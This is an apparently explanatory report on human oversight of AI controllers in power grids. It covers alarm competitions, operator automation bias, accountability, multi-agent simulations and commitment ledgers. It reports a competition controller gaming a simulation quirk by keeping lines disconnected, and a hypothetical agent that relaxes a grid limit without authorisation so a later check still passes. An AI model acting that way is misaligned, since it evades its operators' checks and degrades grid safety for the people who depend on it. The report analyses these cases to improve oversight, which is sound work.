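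The project has published more tools and test plans than results. CORDIS lists 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios across the three sectors, and programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) proposes a related method for measuring how well congestion agents withstand disturbances. The CORDIS report also claims that an agent trained to imitate good decisions outperformed agents trained by reinforcement learning, but gives no figures. The project coordinator's February 2026 slides, *AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), present an open-source platform whose "alarm functions" include predicting when an agent will fail. The partners planned to integrate its components at RTE in April 2026. LF Energy, the software foundation that hosts the platform, lists it at the "Sandbox" stage on its web page, *AINETUS*.

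The project's 2026 grid competition produced firmer numbers, though none on alarms. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries, which controlled a larger grid of 186 lines and completed 189 of 208 one-week scenarios. The competition based 80% of the score on operation and 20% on the use of renewable energy, so it didn't measure whether an operator would have had any warning of the 19 failures.

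Part of the entry's success came from a quirk of the simulation. The opponent cancelled its attack on a region if any line it could attack there was already out of service, so the controller kept one such line per region disconnected. In 764 test runs by the developers, it faced 62 attacks and completed 706 runs. Without the deliberate disconnections, it faced 2,378 attacks and completed 679. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that a real attacker could choose another line and exploit the lost redundancy. A real grid operator who did this would give up spare capacity that the N-1 rule exists to protect and gain no protection from storms or equipment faults.

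The entry also had a fault that an operator who saw only its results would have had no reason to suspect. On the competition's platform, the controller kept estimating the effects of its actions from the grid's original layout, even after it had changed that layout. A fuller simulation checked the actions proposed from these estimates, which may be why the controller still scored well.

### What a simulation can show about a handover

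Researchers can simulate hundreds of blackouts under controlled conditions and count how many were preceded by a timely warning, which no utility could do on a real grid. An agent that misses 3 of its 8 failures on a small simulated grid isn't ready to be the only thing that calls an operator. A good result is weaker evidence that an agent is ready, because the 2021 agents could observe the complete state of the grid at every step. Real control rooms have faulty sensors and missing data, which may cause an agent to misjudge both the state of the grid and its own need for help.

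The larger gap is that the simulated operator never does anything. Every alarm uses the same amount of the budget, which recovers at the same rate whether the last ten alarms were true or false. A real operator who had answered ten false alarms might be slow to answer the eleventh. The 35 minutes are also a design choice that Marot and colleagues say future competitions may adjust, not a measurement of how long people need. AI4REALNET plans tests with human operators, which could supply that measurement.

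The operator would also take over a grid that the agent has already changed. Before one of its blackouts, the runner-up in 2021 made a long series of switching actions that moved the grid far from its normal layout. An operator alerted then would have to work out what the agent had done and why before looking for a remedy. Some obvious remedies might be unavailable, since an agent had to wait about 15 minutes before acting on the same equipment again. Of the six conditions for an override, the alarm helps with noticing the fault and having time to act. It does not provide skill or a fallback, and the agent's last actions may have made the fallback harder to use.

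An alarm also affects who gets the blame. Bessa's slides state that humans remain accountable, and a log showing an alarm 15 minutes before a blackout would appear to make the operator responsible for the failure. A fair accountability rule would transfer responsibility to the operator only if the alarm left enough time to act. Researchers could test part of this in simulation, without human participants, by returning to the moment of each alarm and searching for any series of actions that would still have prevented the blackout. If they found none even with hours of computing, it would be unreasonable to expect an operator to find one in 35 minutes.

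## Whether operators catch wrong advice

In the grid competitions, the operator who received the alarms was represented only by a budget of points. A real person can accept incorrect advice from a machine or reject correct advice, which *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, a study of decision aids, calls "misuse" and "disuse". Automation bias can also cause omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the automation did not detect it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, takes this term from Mosier and colleagues. Control-room staff in Ohio faced this situation in 2003, when their alarm software had stopped without their knowledge.

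A test of human oversight has to measure both how often operators accept wrong advice (misuse) and how often they reject correct advice (disuse). Without checking any advice, an operator could avoid misuse by rejecting everything or avoid disuse by accepting everything.

### A recommender that the operator did not trust

The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested a machine-learning adviser called ACAT in a replica of a utility control room. ACAT recommended remedies when contingency analysis, the simulation used for N-1 checks, showed that losing a component would push the grid past its limits. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes ACAT as an early prototype trained on a single test grid with a fixed layout.

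Only one person took part. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, a companion paper (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control-room operation. Over parts of three days, he solved seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, never repeating a scenario on the same day. He could consult an operations manual, test actions in a simulator before taking them, and ignore ACAT.

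The table compares his first attempt without ACAT to his attempt with it. The action penalty measures how much he changed the grid, and the remaining violations measure how far the grid was still outside its limits after his changes. Lower is better in every column.

| Scenario | Seconds, without / with ACAT | Action penalty, without / with | Remaining violations, without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
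| High voltage in the north (easy) | 591 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 113 / 8 |
| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 | 0 / 0 |
| Overloaded lines into the west (easy) | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 | 0 / 0 |
| Lost transformer in the south (medium) | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 | 0 / 0 |
| Risk of voltage collapse, lost line (medium) | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 | 0 / 0 |
| Voltage collapse, lost transformer (medium) | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 | 46 / 79 |
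| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 | 1 / 0 |

The engineer was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three. (The zero is a scenario he solved from memory.) The time differences are not statistically significant, and the order of the trials distorts them because in three of the four slower scenarios he worked with ACAT first, before he knew the grid well.

In the scenario with the lost transformer in the south, the operator took almost twice as long with ACAT, partly because he ran more checks on its recommendation. The order of the runs can't explain the extra time, since he had already solved the scenario without ACAT. His solution with ACAT changed the grid half as much. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, because he also did better when he repeated the scenario without ACAT, with a penalty of 285 in only 150 seconds. Checking good advice can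 therefore take longer than working without it. The manual allowed 15 minutes to correct the most serious low voltages, and he spent slightly more than that on this one scenario.

ACAT too often recommended load shedding (cutting off customers), which is an operator's last resort, and it never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations. The engineer solved the scenarios without cutting anyone off, but this is weak evidence that he could tell good advice from bad, because he often disregarded ACAT altogether. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust in it was between 1.73 and 2.29 on a 5-point scale, compared with 3.00 to 3.33 for the written procedures. He distrusted it even where the measurements suggest it helped.

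ACAT's worst advice was also easy to recognise because it departed from normal practice. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that is harder to catch, in which an attacker tampers with a document that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but consistent with procedure, and a hurried operator accepts it. The example is not based on data, but as AI advisers improve, a larger share of their remaining errors is likely to fit procedure in this way.

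Two of the scenarios show the limits of human checking. In the voltage collapse caused by a lost transformer, the engineer found a solution that removed every violation in the simulator. He then left out one of its steps, confident it was unnecessary, and the grid ended up outside its limits. A control room that requires a simulation before anyone follows the AI should also require one before anyone departs from a tested plan. In the hardest scenario, the simulator's contingency analysis failed to reach a solution, so he had only the manual and ACAT to rely on. He coped, but an operator in that position has to accept or refuse the advice without the usual means of checking it.

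*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, reports that a person working with the AI recommender matched or beat the person alone in 57% of scenarios, measured by how much they adjusted the grid. In the other 43%, the person did better alone. The person and the AI together beat the AI alone in 83% of scenarios. Wenskovitch and colleagues took their penalty measures from this group's work, so the two papers may share trials and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

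The engineer's distrust doesn't seem unusual. Tim Yin, a researcher quoted by PNNL (2023), said that almost none of the hundreds of papers on machine learning in power systems had led to real use, and that "many operators simply don't trust ML".

### A recommender that operators liked

Operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of the German one, have been more positive about GridOptions, the tool that offers them several options. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested it in the control room with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through 11 small tasks without failing any, and four needed no help. The average trust score across all eight was 69 out of 100.

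Three of the operators then used the tool freely while the researchers recorded them. They rated its usability at 92 out of 100 and their workload at 0. The researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round, so the ratings may be too favorable.

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that the test included no case where the AI gave a less than ideal solution. The test shows that operators can use GridOptions, but not that they would notice if it were wrong. The claim that showing several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance is therefore still untested in this control room. The operators also sometimes skipped the last step, which was to open the substation drawing and see the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping it saves time when the tool is right, but they would miss an error in those actions at that step.

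In TenneT's next study, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) asked operators to think aloud during two sessions in the control room. The operators' decisions depended heavily on how much time they had and how uncertain the forecast was. An operator is therefore never in a very good position to catch an error, because the forecasts behind a recommendation may disagree a day ahead, when there is time to examine it, and there is little time to question it in real time, when the problem is clear.

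This study and the GridOptions test come from people involved in AI4REALNET, the European project behind much of the research on grid-control agents. CORDIS lists the project's results up to September 2025, which include protocols for measuring operators' workload, trust and experience, but no findings from operators. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, slides by Fallon (2026), describes plans to use PNNL's control room for both operator training and human-factors studies.

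### How often people accept wrong advice

Medical studies have produced clearer numbers, because researchers can give many clinicians the same cases with deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

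| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the advice was wrong. For illustration, if a control room received 10 wrong recommendations a year and its operators caught 45.5% of them, they would miss 5.45. That is almost the same number as in the earlier example of common-cause failure, where half of the errors came from data that also misled the operator, although here the operators would have good data.

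Other experiments found less deference. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), participants chose where to drill on a grid of cells, with advice of varying accuracy. They relied on the advice about as much as its accuracy warranted. Matching reliance to accuracy may be easier in a game than in a control room, where operators often never learn the consequences of refusing a recommendation.

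Trust influences both kinds of mistake. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped decisions by how much people trusted an AI adviser just before deciding. People accepted more bad advice when their trust was higher (a correlation of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and rejected more good advice when it was lower (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations compare averages for each level of trust, so they would overstate how well trust predicts a single decision. Still, they suggest that an organisation can't fix its oversight simply by telling staff to trust the AI more or to trust it less. The PNNL engineer would probably have benefited from more trust, and the radiologists from less.

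The results may transfer only partly to grids. A radiologist has to judge an ambiguous image, while a grid engineer can simulate a recommendation before acting on it. This is an advantage if the simulator has correct data and there is time to run it. But the radiologists received wrong advice in 30% of the later cases, which gave them many chances to become suspicious. An AI fit for a control room would be wrong far less often, and its operators might go months without seeing an error.

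Automation research in other fields suggests that more capable systems may also make failures harder to handle. Wenskovitch and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), which found that automation errors have the most severe consequences where the degree of automation is highest. An operator who receives a finished plan, rather than a forecast from which to plan the response, may have no alternative in mind when the plan turns out to be wrong.

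### Bainbridge on the work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial process control, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that people are poorly placed to monitor an automated system or to take over when it fails. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, but they leave operators these two jobs because they can't work out how to automate them.

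Even a highly motivated person's attention declines within about half an hour of watching a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Monitoring a computer's decisions is harder still. If a company installed the computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, the operator can't check in real time whether it has chosen correctly and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

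Taking over requires more skill than routine work because the operator usually has to deal with an unusual fault. But manual skills deteriorate without use, and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. An operator who has only been watching also takes over more slowly, because they have to work out during the emergency what the plant is doing and what it will do next. An operator who had been in control for hours would already have a sense of this.

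Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to monitor an automated plant have usually run it by hand, and that later generations won't have those skills. This affects how to read the TenneT results, because senior operators who learned to relieve congestion without GridOptions may be better at spotting a strange recommendation than the colleagues who replace them in 15 years, even if both score equally well at using the tool.

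*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Grid operators' work consists mainly of this kind of thinking, so it may be more vulnerable to loss of practice than hand-flying is.

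Making emergencies rarer can justify some loss of operator skill, as long as staff still handle enough of the emergencies that remain. Suppose a control room without AI faces 10 dangerous situations a year and its staff handle 95% of them, leaving 0.5 failures. An AI reduces the number of situations to 2, but the staff are out of practice. If they handle 80%, there are 0.4 failures, a small improvement. If they handle only 70%, there are 0.6, and the grid is worse off than before. The break-even point in this example is 75%, and an organisation can only know that its staff are above it if it keeps testing them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely requires human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

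### Elish on who gets the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that after a failed takeover, the operator closest to an automated system can bear the moral and legal blame for the system's failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused on the errors of people who had limited control over what the automation did or showed them.

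After a blackout, investigators will know which of the AI adviser's recommendations was wrong, and it will seem obvious that the grid operator should have refused it. They may pay less attention to the hundreds of earlier recommendations that were correct, or to how little time the operator had. If the operator instead refused good advice, that will be in the log too. An operator who expects blame in both cases has a reason to follow the AI, because a mistake that others would also have made is easier to defend.

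Some evidence also supports holding people accountable. *Check the box!*, a study of automation bias in hiring, reviews flight-simulator experiments in which automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This is consistent with Elish, because responsibility gives people a motive to check but can improve their decisions only if they have the information and time to do so. An accountability rule for AI advice should therefore require a record of what the operator could see, how much time they had left and which checks were available. It should also name who is responsible for the model and its data. Thapa and colleagues list unclear responsibility between vendor and operator as a weakness in their grid example.

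### What helps people to check

Telling people about automation bias appears to help. In one of the flight-simulator experiments reviewed in *Check the box!*, participants who were told about the bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than those who weren't. But crews were as prone to the bias as individuals, which supports the earlier doubts about requiring a second signature.

Information from outside the AI may help operators more than an explanation of its reasoning. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) summarises experiments in which people received context about the decision. Their judgement improved, their trust matched the AI's reliability more closely, and they performed better with the AI whether or not it was accurate. On a grid, this context might be a field crew's report or a measurement that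 the AI doesn't use.

It is less clear that displaying uncertainty helps operators catch wrong advice. Yin and Fallon have explored confidence scores for machine learning on grid data at PNNL. Operators can use low scores to decide where to look first, but an error the model is confident about would get a high score, and operators might pay it even less attention than they would without a score. Wenskovitch and colleagues doubt that transparency alone would have fixed ACAT. Its advice first had to improve, and it had to identify substations by the names operators know instead of the numbers in its model.

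Dividing the work between the operator and the AI can also keep operators thinking. In the real-time design by Koster and colleagues, the AI detects an outage and signals its urgency. The operator looks at the remedies already calculated, then sets limits for a new search, such as the region to consider, before the AI presents its options. The operator thus helps shape the answer, although the alert and the existing plans may already have influenced the operator's view. The simulated chemical plant in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) left less of the diagnosis to operators, because a panel gave them the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm. This may save minutes, but operators then begin with the machine's diagnosis. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* proposes that an assistant should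 sometimes require operators to reflect or contribute, and should point out patterns in their behaviour, so that they keep learning.

Bainbridge's remedies were regular periods of manual control and, where that is too risky, practice on simulators. The PNNL test gives some indication of how much practice can help. When the engineer repeated three scenarios without ACAT, his times fell from 591, 468 and 462 seconds to 194, 150 and 190. Some of this improvement surely came from remembering the particular scenarios, so it is weak evidence of how practice would help in an unfamiliar emergency. Bainbridge recognised a similar limit in simulator training, since instructors can only simulate failures that somebody has thought of.

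Drills could cover wrong advice from the AI as well as its loss. An instructor could insert a few faulty recommendations among many good ones and count how many of each the operator refuses. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing whether their tool helps operators detect such errors. Repeating the exercise every year would show whether skills were declining, which a count of completed training hours can't do.

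### Why an override is not always a correction

Control rooms can count how often staff override their software's recommendations, but this count is easy to misread. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations a year, of which 10 are wrong. An operator refuses 9 of the wrong ones and about 50 (5%) of the 990 good ones. Only 9 of these 59 overrides (15%) correct an error. An operator who refused 59 recommendations at random would have the same override rate but would catch an average of 0.6 errors.

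Many departures from the software's advice are neither corrections nor mistakes. Dispatch software may rank power stations by price, and an operator may skip the cheapest because it can't start in time, because its output would overload a line, or because its owner has just reported a fault. The software may have been right given its data, while the operator had newer information. Operators may also choose a familiar station out of habit when the cheaper one would have worked. A list of skipped stations doesn't show which of these reasons applied.

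A falling override rate may mean that the AI has improved or that operators have stopped checking its advice. To find out which, the organisation has to save the grid's state at the time of a decision and later simulate both the AI's recommendation and the operator's action. It should also do this for a sample of accepted recommendations, because the bad advice that operators missed will be among them.

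## Several AI controllers on one grid

Many companies make decisions that affect the flow of power on a grid, and each may run its own AI. This removes the single point of failure only if the AIs can do each other's jobs. Suppose ten AIs each fail on 1% of days, independently. If any one of them can do the whole job, it goes undone only when all ten fail on the same day, which practically never happens. If each controls its own power stations or batteries, and a failure by any of them can disrupt the grid, the chance of at least one such failure on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Companies trading power on the same grid are mostly in the second situation, because they don't stand in for each other.

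### RAND's simulation of spreading AI

In a 2025 article, the US research organisation RAND described thousands of simulations in which the grid's overall performance began to decline as more "grid operators" used AI. The RAND working paper behind the article, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley et al., 2025), adapted a game-theory model that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. The "grid operators" are power producers and load aggregators rather than control-room staff. Producers choose how much to generate, while aggregators combine many consumers' demand and choose how much of it to serve.

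The measure of performance is social welfare, which in simplified form is

benefits to aggregators − costs of generation − λ × |consumption + losses − generation|.

The last term is the imbalance between supply and demand, and λ is large enough for this imbalance to influence every player's choices. At each step, the software cuts some players off from communication at random and picks one player to move. If that player is still connected, it chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(T × payoff). It nearly always takes the best action when T is high, but sometimes takes a poor one when T is lower.

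Tapia and colleagues gave the AI players one of four advantages at a time. They could choose from every possible action, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one. Alternatively, they got more turns, lost their connection half as often, or had a higher T. The number of adopters was 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 of each type, and further tests gave AI to only one type. Each setting ran 50 times for 1,000 steps. (The results in the paper come to roughly 1,500 runs.)

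Only the wider choice of actions caused the slip. The best possible welfare was close to 0.

| Setting | Welfare |
|---|---|
| One AI producer and one AI aggregator | About −15,000, reached slowly |
| Three of each | About −16,000, reached faster |
| Larger numbers of each | A growing number of runs fell towards about −4.5 million |
| All players limited to small changes, with the other AI advantages kept | About −970,000, stable |
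| All players free to take any action (the original model) | Near 0 at first, but many runs fell to about −4.5 million |

In one place the paper describes six adopters of each type as stable, and in another as unstable, so the turning point is uncertain. It also doesn't convert the scores into money or lost supply.

### Why performance slipped

Tapia and colleagues attribute the fall to rare bad choices by players with a wide range of actions. Suppose a producer that can take any action cuts its output by 300 megawatts by mistake, and the other players can each change by only 20 per turn. They need 15 well-chosen turns to restore the balance, and other turns will be lost to players who are disconnected or make mistakes. If the first producer had also been limited to 20 megawatts, a single turn could have corrected the error. The players without AI therefore acted as a buffer, and their number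 fell as AI spread.

RAND's article attributes the slip more to operators without AI, who struggled to understand and respond to the AI players' unexpected moves. The paper does mention that limited players may be unable to compensate for a large swing. But the original model supports the buffer explanation, because welfare also collapsed there, even though every player could take any action and none had to keep up with better-equipped rivals.

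The "AI" players in this result differed from the others only in having more options, and they made poor choices under the same rule as everyone else. A real AI might have more options and also choose better among them. The main tests didn't combine these two advantages, so we can't tell from them whether better choices would have prevented the slip.

Tapia and colleagues suggest that the low score may be the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own action. The gap between the two scores would then be the price of anarchy, the loss that results when everyone pursues their own interest. If so, scores in the settings with few AI players may also fall, only more slowly, and 1,000 steps may have been too few to show the drop. They call for longer runs.

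There are other reasons for caution. The paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and its version of the original model didn't fully reproduce the published results. The model doesn't include overloaded lines or cascading failures, so a low score does not represent a blackout. It also has no central operator who could order several players to correct an imbalance together. Tapia and colleagues think such coordination might allow a recovery, and real system operators routinely give such orders. The simulation is therefore better evidence of why a grid with many AI controllers needs an override than of how a grid with an override would behave.

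The paper recommends human oversight, limits on what an AI may do, and using AI only in less critical positions. Such limits made the simulated system stable, but its score was about 60 times further from the optimum than with a few unrestricted AI players.

### Why A-CPES keeps agents out of the fastest loops

The simulated players were at least limited to a fixed list of actions. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that receive a goal and work out the steps themselves. In each cycle, an agent gathers information, decides what problem to solve, runs tools such as optimisers and simulators, and carries out the result. It may delegate tasks to other agents, and it stores a record of what worked.

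Existing authorisation rules cover individual actions, such as an order, a switching step or a new setting, so they don't fit an agent that chooses its own actions. For example, if no schedule satisfies every limit on the grid, the agent might relax one limit to get a solution, even though nobody authorised it to do so. The schedule may still pass a later check, because the check uses the relaxed limit.

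The framework keeps agents out of protection and the first layer of frequency control, which work in milliseconds to seconds. Engineers must be able to test such equipment before installation and rely on it to behave the same way afterwards. An agent's behaviour depends on what it has read, what it remembers, which tools it has and which other agents it has delegated to, so last month's test may not predict how it behaves today. Its flexibility is more useful for decisions that take minutes to days, where people already combine information from many sources. How much freedom it should have depends on how much varied information the decision needs, how hard an error is to reverse, and how much time people have to react.

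| Mode | What the agent may do | Role of people | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Nothing outside its own analysis | Read the results | Any |
| Advisory | Propose plans, such as outage schedules | Review every cycle | Hours to days |
| Approval | Reschedule generation during the day | Check at set points | Minutes to hours |
| Envelope | Control voltage or storage within limits | Step in when it leaves the limits | Seconds to minutes |
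| Negotiation | Sign commitments with other parties | Audit afterwards | The settlement cycle |

In the negotiation mode, a person can't override the agent once it has signed, because the other party is relying on the commitment.

At the two highest levels of autonomy, Zhang and colleagues would require regular drills in which staff switch the agent off and have to take over within the original time scale. Few other proposals test skill, time and fallback together. However, nobody has tested the framework. They present its eight failure modes as predictions that could prove wrong, because the few existing prototypes run only on simulators. They also argue, without data, that an agent is of little use unless it has all its functions, including delegation. That claim is worth testing separately, since an operator could avoid one of the eight failures by leaving delegation out.

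### A battery fleet promised twice

Delegation causes a failure when agents at different levels promise the same resource to different buyers. Suppose a company controls batteries that can deliver 100 megawatts. Its main agent sells all 100 to the transmission operator as reserve from 17:00 to 19:00. A second agent, which handles local sales for the first, sells the same 100 to the distributor, the company that runs the local network, to relieve an overloaded transformer. Both contracts look valid, and the two buyers' books show a total of 200 megawatts.

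The transmission operator needs 1,000 megawatts of reserve to cover the loss of its largest power station, and has contracted exactly that much, including the batteries. At 17:00 the distributor calls on the batteries and they discharge at full power. At 17:30 the power station fails. The operator calls on all its reserve but gets only 900 megawatts more, because the batteries are already at full power. Its N-1 check had passed because it counted the batteries' contracted capacity instead of what they could still deliver.

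The same batteries can legitimately serve one buyer in the morning and another in the evening, but the record of these sales needs to include stored energy as well as megawatts. If the batteries hold 200 megawatt-hours and discharge at full power from 17:00 to 19:00, they are empty when a reserve contract starts at 19:00, even though the two contracts don't overlap.

Zhang and colleagues propose a commitment ledger, in which every promise corresponds to a physical quantity that no other promise can use. To catch this case, an entry would need the identity of the batteries and their meters, the power and energy promised, the direction (charging or discharging), the hours and the buyer. The ledger would accept a new promise only if two conditions held:

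- in every period, the total power promised is no more than the power available;
- the total energy promised before the next recharge is no more than the energy stored.

The second sale would fail the first condition. This check has to come before the agent signs, since an audit after 19:00 would find the error too late.

### Who would keep the ledger

The framework doesn't name an owner. In Britain, the obvious candidate is Elexon, which the energy regulator appointed to align local and national markets for flexibility (paid changes in when people and businesses use or produce power). According to Energy Live News' *Elexon resets flexibility market plan* (2026), Elexon is working on a single register of assets with common identifiers, rules on which network operator has priority when two call on the same asset, and ways for assets to serve several markets without double counting. The plan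 doesn't cover system operators' own operational decisions.

A register of assets would show two buyers that they are dealing with the same batteries, but not what the battery company has promised from them for each hour. If Elexon kept a ledger of those promises, it could be responsible for refusing duplicates. The battery company would be responsible for every promise its agents made, and the transmission operator for counting only reserve confirmed in the ledger. Without that last duty, the operator could keep relying on its own contracts.

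The register is due by 30 September 2027. The regulator's first review, Ofgem's *Market Facilitator and Flexibility Market Asset Registration (FMAR) annual performance assessment report* (2026), rates delivery of the register up to March 2026 as 2 out of 5, or "Poor", citing weak planning and unsettled design decisions. Ofgem acknowledges some progress since then.

Double claims already happen without AI. Britain's capacity market pays companies to be available in future years, and some of them have registered the same household equipment. CMAG's *Duplicate MPANs sub-group* (2026), slides for a working group on the market's rules, suggests that customers may have signed with two companies that didn't know about each other. The companies have no shared database to check. The market's settlement body accepts the first claim and notifies the second company, but it has no remit to decide which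 contract is valid.

Another British scheme, the Demand Flexibility Service, does the opposite and assigns a disputed meter to the company that signed up the customer most recently. The same battery could therefore be assigned to one company in the first market and another in the second, even if both companies follow the rules. AI agents could make such conflicts more common by signing contracts faster than people can compare them.

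A different solution is to let one party handle all the offers. *Probabilistic Flexibility Aggregation of DERs for Ancillary Services Provision* (2025) outlines an arrangement in which the distributor checks and combines local offers, the transmission operator selects from the combined offers, and the distributor sends the commands. This would prevent the double sale in the example, but every local offer would then depend on the distributor's software. A central ledger has the same weakness, so it needs a fallback, such as honouring existing promises and accepting no new ones while it is down. It also needs occasional unannounced tests of whether the batteries deliver.

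### Controllers that cancel each other out

Even with accurate records, two controllers that each work as intended can counteract each other. ENA's *Primacy Rules Framework* (2025), from the trade association of British and Irish network companies, describes how this happens where a local network is already exporting as much power as it can. If the national system operator orders one generator to produce 10 megawatts more, the distributor's automatic system may cut another generator's output by 10 megawatts to protect the local lines, leaving the grid with no additional power.

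ENA recommends giving the distributor priority when the national operator's order would push the local network towards its limit. In one such case, it estimates annual costs of about £26 million with this rule and £40 million with the opposite one. When the order would relieve the local network, the national operator should have priority, and the distributor should not offset the relief by letting other generators produce more. Besides these rules, both organisations need data on where their actions might conflict.

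### Separate companies, shared models

Controllers that look independent may depend on the same supplier. Thapa and colleagues include training data, models, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels in the AI supply chain, and warn that a compromise there can affect otherwise independent organisations. A map of power lines wouldn't show these connections. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes a similar point about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. A defect in a foundation model can spread to all the applications built on it, so their failures may be correlated.

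If the ten AIs share a model and always fail together, failures occur on 1% of days instead of 9.6%, but each failure affects all ten. Suppose ten companies each control 100 megawatts of batteries, and seven use the same model. Each company has only 10% of the capacity, but the shared model controls 70%. If a faulty update stops those seven fleets while they are discharging at full power, the grid loses 700 megawatts. If it makes them charge at full power instead, the change is 1,400 megawatts, more than the 1,000 megawatts of reserve in the earlier example.

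A system operator can prepare for this only if companies disclose which models, cloud services and data feeds they use. The operator could then simulate a shared model failing or making errors at several companies at once, as it does the loss of several lines from a common cause. Companies could also install updates on different days, so that a fault shows up in one fleet before it reaches the rest.

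California's grid operator is a documented example of dependence on an outside supplier, though not of a shared failure. In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan describe its pilot with the energy software company OATI, in which large language models help process requests for planned maintenance. If other grid operators adopted the same tool, a fault in it could affect them all. There seems to be no public record of several energy companies' AI controllers failing together because of a shared model.

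### Measuring concentrated control

Counting companies can therefore understate how concentrated control is. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose measuring a decision-maker's power as

rate × impact × reach,

where rate is how often it makes decisions, impact is their average size, and reach is the number of places where they take effect. They call the result "decision-energy density". To measure control, they multiply it by the share of decisions that take effect without anyone outside being able to reverse them in a meaningful way.

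Suppose one AI makes 12 decisions an hour, each changing the output of 20 battery sites by 5 megawatts per site. Its score is 12 × 5 × 20 = 1,200. Another makes one decision an hour that changes a single power station's output by 1,200 megawatts, and also scores 1,200. The second can exceed the grid's 1,000 megawatts of reserve with one mistake, while the first would have to make many mistakes in the same direction. An average doesn't show this difference, so a grid operator would also need to know the largest change each AI could make at once.

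The measure also depends on what counts as one decision-maker. In the battery example, adding up the seven fleets under the shared model would reveal its share of control, which scoring each company separately would hide. Advice is harder to score because a forecast takes effect only through other people's decisions, so its formal share of control may be zero even if nobody ever questions it. Shu and Wei recognise that human approval can become a formality, but they give no way to measure when it has.

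Shu and Wei also acknowledge the objection that decision-energy may be a metaphor rather than a measurable quantity. They reply that economists find market power useful without treating it as a physical thing. But economists can at least calculate market shares from sales, whereas the impact of a grid decision could be measured in megawatts, customers cut off or the cost of reversing it, and each choice may produce a different ranking. They have not calibrated decision-energy on any real system, and they do not say at what level of concentration human oversight would stop working.

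## The 2003 North American blackout and its unnoticed software failure

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Alarm software in an Ohio control room had stopped working without any sign, and the operators kept treating the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy. AI played no part in the blackout, but an AI adviser could fail with just as little warning.

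The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the lost demand at 61,800 megawatts across eight states and Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimated costs in the United States alone ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

### The afternoon of 14 August

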